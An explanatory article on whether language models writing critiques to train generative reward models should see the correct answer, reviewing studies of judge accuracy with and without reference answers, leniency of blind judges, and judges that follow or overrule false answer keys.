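# Showing or hiding the correct answer when a strong model writes critiques to train reward models

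## What does it mean to show or hide the answer when a model writes critiques?

A reward model evaluates a language model's output and returns a signal of its quality. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes several uses for this signal. During training, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs receive higher rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works this way, using a reward model that imitates people's choices between pairs of answers. After training, a reward model can rank several answers to the same question so that the system returns the best one (best-of-N selection). Researchers in mathematics often call a reward model a "verifier" because it evaluates whether an answer is correct.

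The most widely used kind of reward model outputs only a numerical score. Developers build it by adding a final layer to a language model to produce this score, then training the model on labelled examples. If the labels are preferences, training pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. If the labels are "correct" and "incorrect", the score represents the probability that the response is correct.

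A generative reward model writes before it scores. It produces a critique, which is an explanation of what is right or wrong in the response, and closes with a verdict: correct or incorrect, or which of two responses is better. A number is still available at the end. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model of this kind, GenRM, to write a critique *c* of a response *y* to a question *x* and then to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question whether the response is correct. The score is the probability of the "Yes":

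$$r(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c)$$

By default they average this over 32 separately sampled critiques, so that one bad critique does less damage.

A school arithmetic problem from their paper illustrates the difference between the two designs. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it. What percentage of her working time did she spend editing? The response under review correctly calculates 2 hours for recording and 7.5 hours in total, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12%. The correct answer is 1.5 / 7.5 = 20%. (The response also includes a multiplication by 100, which would give 1,200%, but ignores it.) The number-only verifier scored this response 0.84 out of 1. GenRM scored it 0.25, and its critique identified the unconverted minutes. This is one hand-picked case and is little evidence of accuracy in general, but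 a reader can check the fault named in the critique against the response, which isn't possible with a score alone.

A language model needs more than a prompt to write good critiques. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, found that their base model lacked the ability to critique, which made it hard to improve through reinforcement learning alone, so they first trained it on written examples. Labels alone provide little information for such training, because the label "incorrect" doesn't identify what went wrong. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, trained a verifier on 30,000 written critiques before the usual training on labels. This small set of critiques raised accuracy slightly, from 86.2% to 87.3%, when the verifier chose among sampled answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

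People can write the critiques, but this is expensive. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has human critiques for only 12,000 of its 60,000 training examples. Most developers therefore use a capable language model, the labelling model, to write critiques, and must decide whether to include the correct answer in its prompt. A critique is answer-blind if the prompt contains only the question and the response, and answer-conditioned if the prompt also contains the reference, meaning the correct answer with or without the working that leads to it.

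### From questions to a trained reward model

The pipeline starts with questions whose answers are known and a mix of right and wrong responses to them. Zhang and colleagues took about 7,200 problems from GSM8K, sampled 50 solutions to each from a language model, and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used seven models to answer 452,000 problems. They kept only problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution, which left 665,000 responses. Comparing each response's final answer with the known one labels it as right or wrong before any critiques are written.

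To get the critique, Zhang and colleagues then prompt the labelling model to act as a maths teacher who grades the solution step by step and uses an "Expected Answer" to find any erroneous step. This "Expected Answer" is a whole model-generated solution that reaches the right result. The labelling model need not be stronger than the model it grades: Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the critiques. Yang and colleagues also tell the labelling model that the ground truth is hidden from the student, and forbid it to mention a "ground truth" or a "correct answer". Otherwise, critiques could cite the reference answer, which would train the reward model to cite an answer it will never have.

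The verdict filter then keeps a critique only if its verdict matches the known label. This removes plain misjudgements, but with two possible verdicts, a random guess passes half the time. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason why blind critiques are often poor even after filtering. Suppose an answer-blind labelling model works out the correct verdict in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest. It passes the filter in 80% of cases, and a quarter of the surviving critiques rest on a lucky guess. With the reference in the prompt, the model has less need to guess, but the filter also tests less, because the model can compare 12% with 20% and decide the verdict before looking at any of the steps.

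The labels have errors too. An answer checker sometimes rejects a correct answer written in an unusual form, and a response can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues guard against both by discarding all critiques of a response unless more than half of them agree with the checker.

Before training, the developers remove the reference. If *z* stands for whatever extra information the labelling model received, it writes its critique from one set of inputs and the reward model learns to produce the same text from a smaller set:

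$$c \sim p_{\text{label}}(c \mid x, y, z), \qquad \text{then maximise } \log p_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the reward model being trained. Zhang and colleagues drop *z* so that the training prompts match those the verifier will receive in use, and Tang and colleagues do the same. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the reward model writes its own critiques and is rewarded when its verdict is right. It normally works without the reference in this round too.

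The trained reward model has to judge new responses without seeing the correct answer, though the writer of the critiques it learned from may have seen one. Zhang and colleagues call this reference answer "privileged information". In their published examples, the trained verifier receives no reference but still writes "Expected Answer:" beside each step, very probably because the critiques it learned from contained that phrase.

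### How much the labelling model sees

Showing and hiding are the ends of a range. The table sets out five degrees of disclosure, applied to the song-writing problem.

| Added to the question and the response | For the song-writing problem | What the labelling model must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (no addition) | The verdict, the error and the reason |
| The label | "The response is incorrect." | The error and the reason |
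| The final answer | "20%" | The error and the reason, after a comparison of 12% with 20% |
| A full worked solution | "The total is 7.5 hours; 1.5 / 7.5 = 20%." | Where the response departs from sound working, and why that matters |
| The location of the error | "The last step uses minutes where it needs hours." | Little more than the wording |

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), the models that wrote critiques saw the prompt and the response but no reference answer. They assessed how well the response did what the prompt asked. The reward model then read the critique along with the response and output a number. This design more or less requires a critic that can work without the answer, because the same model must also critique each new response, when no reference answer exists.

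At the next level, the labelling model is given only whether the response is right. This is label-conditioned writing, and it can happen without an explicit statement. *Double-Checker* (2025) uses one critique prompt for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, so the choice of prompt reveals the label. Gao and colleagues first tested GPT-4 without labels, and it judged individual steps correctly 85.1% of the time on GSM8K but only 59.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They then put the correct label of each step into the prompt and had GPT-4 explain it. Because these labels cover every step, they also show where the first error is, which is much more information than a single "incorrect" for the whole response.

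A reference can be a final answer or a worked solution, and papers do not always distinguish the two. Yang and colleagues write "ground-truth solutions" in some places and "ground-truth answers" in others. The difference matters for the critique because the final answer, 20%, is enough to show that the response about Carol is wrong, but not that the error is in the units. A worked solution includes the line 1.5 / 7.5, which the labelling model can compare with the response's 90 / 7.5.

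*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers the upper part of the range within a single dataset. Its labelling model, GPT-4o, received different information about each wrong answer depending on how the answer was produced. If a model had made the error unprompted, GPT-4o received a correct solution. If the wrong answer came from resampling a correct solution from a chosen step onwards, with more randomness, GPT-4o received the correct solution and the likely starting point of the error. If a model had planted a mistake on purpose, the prompt stated exactly where and what it was. For correct responses GPT-4o received no help, and the researchers kept its critique only if it marked every step as right.

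Disclosures can also be combined in ways that a simple scale does not capture. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), which uses critiques to improve a model's own problem solving, the critic's prompt contains a correct solution and also states that the student's answer is wrong. The critic must quote the student's faulty passage word for word, which ties each complaint to something the student wrote. Li and colleagues, by contrast, withhold the label, which is the response people preferred, so that their reward model cannot simply flip its verdict. When every attempt by the model to compare two responses has ended in the wrong verdict, they give it a list of points that a sound critique should cover, with notes on which ones its attempt missed or misstated.

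### Three critiques of one response

Here are three short critiques of the response about Carol. All three are illustrations and do not come from any dataset. An answer-blind labelling model might write:

> Recording took half of 4 hours, which is 2 hours. Adding 1.5 hours of editing gives 7.5 hours in total. Dividing the editing time by the total gives 12%. Each step follows from the one before. Verdict: correct.

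With the reference in view, it might write:

> The recording time and the total of 7.5 hours are right. The last step divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours, which mixes units. The editing time is 1.5 hours, and 1.5 / 7.5 is 20%. Verdict: incorrect.

Or, with the same reference in view:

> The response counts the recording time twice. This inflates the total and pulls the percentage down from 20% to 12%. Verdict: incorrect.

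The last of these is false, because the sum 4 + 2 + 1.5 includes the recording time only once. The complaint is still somewhat plausible, since too large a total would make the percentage too small, which would explain the gap the labelling model could see between 12 and 20. The verdict filter removes the blind critique and keeps the other two because it compares only the verdicts, not the reasons.

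Real critiques can reach the right verdict and still include a wrong reason. GenRM's own critique of this response correctly faults the last step, but it also marks the previous step as incorrect for not converting the editing time to hours, even though the response had already used 1.5 hours there. The trained verifier wrote that critique without a reference, so seeing the answer cannot have directly caused the mistake.

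Showing a model the correct answer may make its verdict more accurate without making its explanation sounder, so the two need to be checked separately. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models chose between two responses, 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. For one small reward model, the rate was 44%. "Flawed" here covers true but trivial complaints as well as false ones, and a language model made the assessment by comparing each critique with one that a person had written. The rates are large even after a generous allowance for that. These models had no answer to look at, so hiding the reference does not guarantee a sound explanation.

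A critique is valid if its claims about the response are true and support the verdict. It is faithful if it states the considerations that produced the verdict. The critique about mixed units is valid but may not be faithful, since its writer may have rejected the response because 12 is not 20 and looked for a cause afterwards. (In STaR, a training method from 2022, writing reasoning towards an answer already supplied is called rationalization.) For training, it also matters whether a critique is reproducible, meaning that a model without the reference could have reached it by its own reasoning. The critique about mixed units is reproducible, since anyone who checks units can find Carol's 90 minutes. Tang and colleagues describe critiques that are not, in which the labelling model approves every intermediate step and then rejects the final answer because it differs from the reference. A reward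 model trained on such critiques cannot make that comparison without the reference.

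## Does seeing the correct answer make verdicts more accurate?

A model with the reference in its prompt can judge the response about Carol by comparing 12% with 20% and seeing that they differ, instead of working through the problem itself. Comparing two answers is usually much easier than solving a problem.

If this account is right, the reference should help most on questions the judge can't solve, and should help only when it is correct. Experiments since 2023 largely support both predictions. They also show that judges sometimes misgrade problems they can solve, so the reference can help even a capable judge.

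### GPT-4 grades maths against its own answers

The early evidence comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chat assistants. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 misgraded elementary maths when judging the assistants' answers. In one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but a wrong answer in the prompt misled it.

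One test of GPT-4 as a judge used ten maths questions. For each question, GPT-4 compared an answer from LLaMA-13B with one from Vicuna-13B, once in each order, which gave 20 judgements. A judgement counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

- With the default prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20.
- With a chain-of-thought prompt, which told GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading, it failed 6 times.
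- With a reference-guided prompt, it failed 3 times.

GPT-4 wrote the references itself, answering each question in a separate call without seeing the assistants' answers. The researchers then added its solution to the judging prompt, so the reference contained only what GPT-4 could produce on its own. The chain-of-thought prompt also had GPT-4 solve the problem, but with the assistants' answers in view, and in many cases it repeated their exact mistake. A judge without a reference has to solve the problem while looking at a possibly wrong solution, which is harder than solving it without seeing one.

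Twenty judgements on ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the 2023 failure count includes only wrong answers that the judge accepted. It leaves out correct answers that the judge rejected, so a judge that rejected every answer would have had no failures. Faulty references can cause such rejections. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the GPT-4 references supplied with MT-Bench's 40 maths and reasoning questions and found faults in 15 of them. Some gave a wrong answer and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Because of a lost minus sign, one reference gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero instead of 3, and a judge that trusts it will reject correct answers.

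### Judges that can and cannot answer the question

Krumdick and colleagues then built a test with references that people had written and checked. Financial professionals wrote the questions for BFF-Bench (Business and Finance Fundamentals), which has 160 questions in 80 two-turn conversations. In one question, the model must calculate a company's expense for the first nine months of a two-year telephone lease paid in three instalments. Each question and its reference, a full worked solution, took about an hour to write, clean and verify. The researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions, with corrected references.

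Six models each answered all 200 questions, which produced 1,200 responses. Each response received three human grades, and the graders marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models also served as judges; the smallest, Gemma 2 2B, could not keep to the output format. In single grading, a judge called one response correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it picked the correct response out of two. Judges could reason before giving a verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts. Each judge worked under three conditions: with no reference, with an unchecked reference it had written itself, and with a human-written reference.

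The researchers measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases where judge and graders agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share where they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if chance agreement is 50%, a judge that agrees with the graders 75% of the time has a kappa of 0.5.

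The table gives the results for single grading, split by whether each judge had answered the question correctly when it took the test itself.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Self-written reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
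| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Judges without a reference did little better than chance on questions they could not answer. The human reference raised kappa on those questions by an average of 0.54 across the five judges, compared with 0.17 on questions they could answer. The gain on questions they could answer fits the 2023 observation that a judge can be misled on a problem it can solve.

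Judges had trouble grading responses to questions they got wrong mostly because they lacked the correct answer. These questions are also likely to be harder, which could make responses to them harder to grade. But when given a human reference, the same judges graded the same responses about as well as they graded responses to questions they got right (last column).

With a reference, GPT-4o scored a kappa of 0.81 on questions it got wrong and 0.59 on those it got right. The gap is probably a side effect of how kappa corrects for chance agreement. When GPT-4o can answer a question, other models often can too, so most responses are correct and chance agreement is high, which lowers kappa for the same number of mistakes. On F1, which has no such correction, GPT-4o scored 0.86 on the questions it got right and 0.84 on those it got wrong.

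The MT-Bench method of letting the judge write its own reference helps when the judge can already answer the question. In pairwise grading, a self-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions GPT-4o could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't. With the human reference, kappa on the questions it couldn't answer was 0.83.

The study probably overstates the benefit of the human references, because the human graders saw the same references and their guidelines told them to grade as if the references were correct. If a reference left out an acceptable alternative, a judge using it could make the same mistake as the graders and still match their grades. The checks on the references reduce this concern but don't remove it.

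### A weak judge with a good reference

Comparing a response with a known answer is easier than solving the problem, so a small model that sees the answer can sometimes grade more accurately than a large one that doesn't. In single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached an overall kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with references it had written itself. In pairwise grading, Qwen with human references had an F1 of 0.85, which was higher than GPT-4o with no reference (0.82) but about the same as GPT-4o with its own references (0.86).

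This suggests that someone building a training set of critiques may improve verdicts more by spending money on checking answers than on a larger labelling model. People don't have to write the answers themselves. For the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges its verified answers as references. Kappa was 0.61, against 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with none. The margins of error for 0.61 and 0.69 overlap, so a reference's correctness seems to matter much more than who wrote it.

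The researchers also tested wrong references, for which people changed the final answer in the human references but kept the style. With these references, kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference on the same questions. Judges rejected many correct responses, as they would if they faithfully compared each response with the wrong reference. When the reference was taken at random from a different question, kappa was 0.50, presumably because judges could see that the reference was irrelevant.

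Some judges nevertheless accepted responses that contradicted the wrong reference. Most of these cases were plain reasoning errors, such as a claim that the response and the reference agreed when they did not. GPT-4o was the only judge observed to reject the reference itself, which it did several times. In one example, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity (a product that pays a steady income) and an individual retirement account. Although GPT-4o had been told in the prompt that the reference was always correct, it wrote that the reference contained significant inaccuracies and rightly marked Phi-4's response as correct.

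A judge with a reference answer in its prompt may draw on its own knowledge as well as comparing the response with the reference. This helps when the reference is wrong but can hurt when the judge is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) traces a class of grading failures to the judge's own knowledge.

References also reduce a model's tendency to favour its own work. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. The difference was especially large when judges had no reference or had written their own, and it shrank when they had one written by a human. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), a test of language models as judges of free-form answers, found that judges with references did not significantly favour their own answers. It also found that a model could accurately judge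 answers to a question it had got wrong once it saw the reference. This matters for training data because the same model often both answers the questions and judges the answers, as Gemini 1.0 Pro did for Zhang and colleagues.

### The same comparison on short answers

BFF-Bench questions have long answers, and the judges tested on it were models from 2024. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on reasoning questions with short, checkable answers. The benchmark has 1,000 questions from 41 sources, divided equally among four answer types: numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple choice and short text. Each question comes with one correct and one incorrect response, labelled by at least two people, so a judge that guesses should score about 50%.

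Yan and colleagues tested twelve judges with and without the reference answer in the prompt. These are seven of them:

| Judge | Accuracy without reference (%) | Accuracy with reference (%) | Gain from the reference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.10 | 81.10 | 19.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.75 | 94.00 | 18.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.90 | 95.80 | 16.90 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.15 | 93.80 | 13.65 |
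| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.50 | 44.15 | −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.10 | 73.05 | 8.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.00 | 83.25 | 8.25 |

Eleven of the twelve judges did worse without the reference answer. Qwen3-32B's error rate rose from 4.2% to 21.1%. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the reference answer slightly outscored the 235-billion-parameter one without it.

The exception was the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, which scored below 50% with or without the reference. A reference doesn't help a judge that can't compare a response against it. The Llama models generally gained less from the reference than the Qwen3 models, and Llama-3.3-70B still gave the wrong verdict one time in six with the correct answer in its prompt.

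Comparing answers can be difficult. Judges in this study often rejected a correct response that listed several values in a different order from the reference, or that left an expression unsimplified. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 maths judgements made with the correct answer in view, in which all the errors involved units. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15% (wrong answers accepted) and no false negatives, while GPT-4o had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10%.

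Human graders need rules for these cases too. Under the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), "December" is incorrect if the reference is "December 20", but "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the extra detail isn't wrong.

To find the limits of comparing answers with a reference, Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 harder cases, all with references, on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on this set, and the best judges scored 87.9%. Because the cases were selected for disagreement, these scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary data, but they show that judges can still make mistakes when they have a reference.

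Yan and colleagues also tested ordinary reward models without a reference, which is how every trained reward model eventually has to work. The models had to score the correct response above the incorrect one. Four general-purpose models did this for 62% to 70% of the questions, and two specialised models did it for 76% and 78%. The general-purpose models scored higher, between 88% and 93%, on RewardBench, a standard test of agreement with preferred responses.

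### What the gap means for training data

The verdict filter removes critiques with wrong verdicts, so the labelling model's accuracy affects how many critiques remain in the data, and which ones.

If a labelling model judged as accurately as Qwen3-32B did on VerifyBench, about 96% of its answer-conditioned critiques would pass the filter, compared with about 79% of its answer-blind ones. Developers can make up the 17-point loss by sampling more critiques, so the bigger concern is which critiques remain. The results of Krumdick and colleagues imply that a blind labelling model will lose most of its critiques on questions it can't answer, so the remaining set will lean towards easier questions. On hard questions, more of the critiques that pass will also be lucky guesses. A blind judge's errors also tend to go in one direction.

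### Blind judges accept too much

A judge that looks for a mistake and finds none will usually call the response correct, but it may have missed an error. Without the correct answer, it has no easy way to tell whether it did, so it will probably accept wrong responses more often than it rejects correct ones.

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found across three languages that judges tended to give credit to incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding the reference changed as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect decisions in some settings, though usually fewer. Comparison with a sample of human grades showed that the changes were generally in the right direction. They recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before trusting it to work without them.

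The same leniency appears when judges give scores instead of verdicts. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time and with no reference. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell good responses from better ones, and they changed from run to run. The paper's explanation is that most responses look strong in isolation. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports a strong positive bias in judging feedback on students' faulty programs. Judges recognised good feedback well but were poor at catching bad feedback.

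Showing judges the correct answer reduces leniency but doesn't eliminate it. When Yan and colleagues assembled their harder cases, they noticed that larger models were more likely to accept incorrect answers, even with the reference available.

This bias harms a set of critiques because critiques of wrong responses carry most of the information about errors. Suppose a blind labelling model recognises 90% of correct responses but only 60% of incorrect ones. From 1,000 of each, the verdict filter would keep 900 critiques that approve a response and 600 that find fault with one. It would discard the other 400 critiques of incorrect responses because the labelling model missed the error, and many of those errors will be the subtle ones that a reward model most needs to learn to find. Developers can rebalance the totals by sampling more critiques of wrong responses, but this won't help much with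 errors that the labelling model never notices.

### Newer models

As models get better at solving problems, they should need the reference less often. The split in *No Free Labels* supports this, as does VerifyBench, where the loss from removing the reference shrank from 19 points for the smallest Qwen3 model to under 14 for the largest. A 2026 reasoning model that solves nearly every problem in a dataset should gain little from seeing the answers. But this extrapolates from older models, and the gain may not disappear entirely, since the reference helped even on problems a judge could already solve.

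The gap in accuracy between judging with and without the correct answer had not closed everywhere by 2026. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kranti and Vajjala, July 2026), a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.645 with neither a reference answer nor relevant knowledge in the prompt. Part of that gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

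Strong recent models also misjudge how serious a mistake is, which knowing the final answer wouldn't fix. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares models' marks for students' maths solutions with experts' marks. No model matched the expert's exact mark more than 38% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 28.7% of the solutions and GPT-5.2 on 41.1%. These figures don't isolate the effect of a reference answer, but the most common fault among the worst disagreements was misjudging the seriousness of an error, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that the student had not shown.

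The choice of training questions may also preserve the accuracy gap between labelling models that see the correct answer and those that don't. A filter like that of Tang and colleagues keeps only problems with at least one wrong solution. This removes the problems that every model solves, on which a labelling model without the answer would have done best. If developers keep choosing problems at the edge of what current models can do, the labelling model will still need the answer for some of them.

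### Scores for verdicts, not for explanations

Almost all of these measurements cover only the verdict. Krumdick and colleagues had their judges write an explanation before each verdict, but they compared only the verdicts with the human grades, and read explanations mainly to learn why judges had gone against a wrong reference. Yan and colleagues also scored only whether each decision was correct. The third critique of Carol's answer would have earned full marks in either study, despite falsely claiming that the response counts the recording time twice.

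The prompts may even encourage such critiques. When *No Free Labels* gave judges a reference, it instructed them to compare the response with the correct answer first and then identify any mistakes. A judge that follows these instructions determines that 12% is wrong before looking for a reason.

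## When does a reference answer mislead the judge or get ignored?

A correct answer in the prompt helps only if the judge uses it, and only if responses that differ from it are wrong. A judge may ignore the reference and grade from what it already knows. When a question has several acceptable answers, a judge that does use the reference may count every difference from it as an error.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

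Lee and colleagues tested whether judges follow the reference by giving them false ones. They used four datasets of short factual questions: NQ-Open (questions typed into a search engine), PopQA (mostly "who" questions), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). For each question they prepared two responses, one with the original answer and one with a false answer. Each judge graded both responses against the original reference and then against the false one, with instructions to grade by the reference it was given.

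One question is how many University of California campuses there are. The original reference is 10 and the false one is 126. Given the false reference, a judge that follows instructions should accept "126" and reject "10".

The false references came in two kinds. A random swap replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, so a question about a goalkeeper could be paired with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as a different goalkeeper. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges accepted it as correct when asked directly.

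The table shows results for seven of the judges on SciQ with random swaps. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns break down the results under the false reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted the response that matched the false reference | Rejected the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
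| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |

A judge that always followed the false reference would score 100% in the third column, and one that graded purely by the truth would score 0%. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The breakdown shows that GPT-4o scored 49.8% by rejecting nearly every response, not by guessing. It seems to have approved only responses that agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to grading by its own knowledge, since it accepted the true answer 77% of the time even though the reference contradicted that answer.

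Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.3% to 92.8% on NQ-Open. These judges had rejected the false answers when asked about them directly, but they mostly accepted them as references.

### Stronger beliefs, weaker obedience

A judge might fail this test because it is bad at following grading instructions. To check, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The gap in accuracy between the original and new references almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions when the reference matched their own answers.

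The gap was also larger when the false reference named a famous person (Dwayne Johnson as the lead in *The Elephant Man*) than when it named an obscure one. On FreshQA, judges deferred to the reference more readily for facts that change quickly, presumably because they had no firm answer of their own.

The researchers tried several prompts on GPT-4o, but these helped only partly. With the standard prompt, its accuracy on SciQ fell by 48.7 points under random swaps. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. Reasoning made GPT-4o worse on three of the four datasets with random swaps, although it helped on all four with plausible swaps.

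The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In every case, GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. For example, one question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference and the response were both "Bing Russell". GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the response wrong.

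### Size, thinking and GPT-5

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no safer, and their comparisons within model families mostly support this. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-2.5 lost 23.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 30.4 at 32 billion and 24.2 at 72 billion. They also say the failure persists even in strong judges, but this fits GPT-4o much better than GPT-5, which lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap.

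The Qwen-3 "thinking" models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, also did better than the ordinary versions. On SciQ with random swaps, the 30-billion-parameter model lost 13.8 points with thinking and 49.3 without. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 40.0 points with thinking and 44.3 without, though thinking helped it more on the other three datasets.

Thinking models follow the reference better, yet asking GPT-4o to reason made it follow the reference worse. Perhaps training a model to reason also teaches it to work out what the instructions require, whereas GPT-4o may have used its reasoning to recall the right answer. The study doesn't test this explanation, and GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning.

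The thinking models also made a different kind of mistake. GPT-4o rejected responses that exactly matched the false reference, whereas the thinking models nearly always accepted them. Most of their remaining errors came from also accepting the true answer, which fit their own knowledge but not the reference. The 4-billion-parameter model did this 76% of the time on SciQ with random swaps.

### Is ignoring a false reference a fault?

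Lee and colleagues argue that a judge gives unreliable scores when it substitutes its own knowledge for the reference answer. An evaluation needs a fixed standard, they argue, and the right answer may have changed since the judge's training or differ between regions. Some datasets also use made-up facts on purpose. In all these cases, the person who wrote the reference has information the judge lacks.

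When a labelling model writes the critiques, the verdict filter keeps those that follow a wrong answer key and discards those that contradict it. Suppose the key for the problem about Carol wrongly gives 12%. The response that mixes minutes and hours is then labelled "correct", and a sound response that reaches 20% is labelled "incorrect". If the labelling model follows the key, it approves the mixed units and finds fault with the sound response. Both critiques match their labels and enter the training data. If the model relies on its own arithmetic instead, it returns the opposite verdicts, and the filter discards both critiques.

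When the labelling model wrongly overrules a correct key, good data is lost. But developers can partly replace lost examples, while a model that follows a wrong key adds incorrect examples to the training data. If the judge's verdict is itself the test score or the training reward, no later filter can catch a mistaken override, so the error directly affects the result.

So it is useful for a labelling model to overrule the reference sometimes, but this is a weak safeguard. Real errors in answer keys tend to be believable, like the lost minus sign in one of the MT-Bench references, and judges overrule believable errors least. When SciQ references were swapped for plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o rejected 39.5% of the wrong responses that matched the reference, Llama-3.3-70B rejected 5.9% and GPT-5 rejected 0.2%. The wrong-reference tests by Krumdick and colleagues fit this pattern, since a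 reference with an altered final answer misled judges far more than one from an unrelated question.

GPT-5 also rejected the true answer in 96.4% of those SciQ cases. A labelling model that behaved this way would have to invent faults in correct responses. Errors in the answer key therefore become more dangerous as models follow it more closely, and developers who use recent models need to check the key separately instead of relying on the labelling model to notice errors.

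All the questions in this study have short factual answers, and the responses simply state them. In a maths problem, the labelling model can rework the solution, which may give it firmer grounds for rejecting a wrong reference answer than a remembered fact would. Whether it would reject wrong reference answers more often is an open question.

### Critics that keep their own wrong view

Models can also fail to use a correct reference answer. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions, then showed it the correct answers and had it criticise its own. They stored the critiques and later added the relevant ones to the model's prompt, so that it could learn from past mistakes without further training. They noticed that the critic sometimes kept its mistaken understanding of a question even after seeing the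 correct answer.

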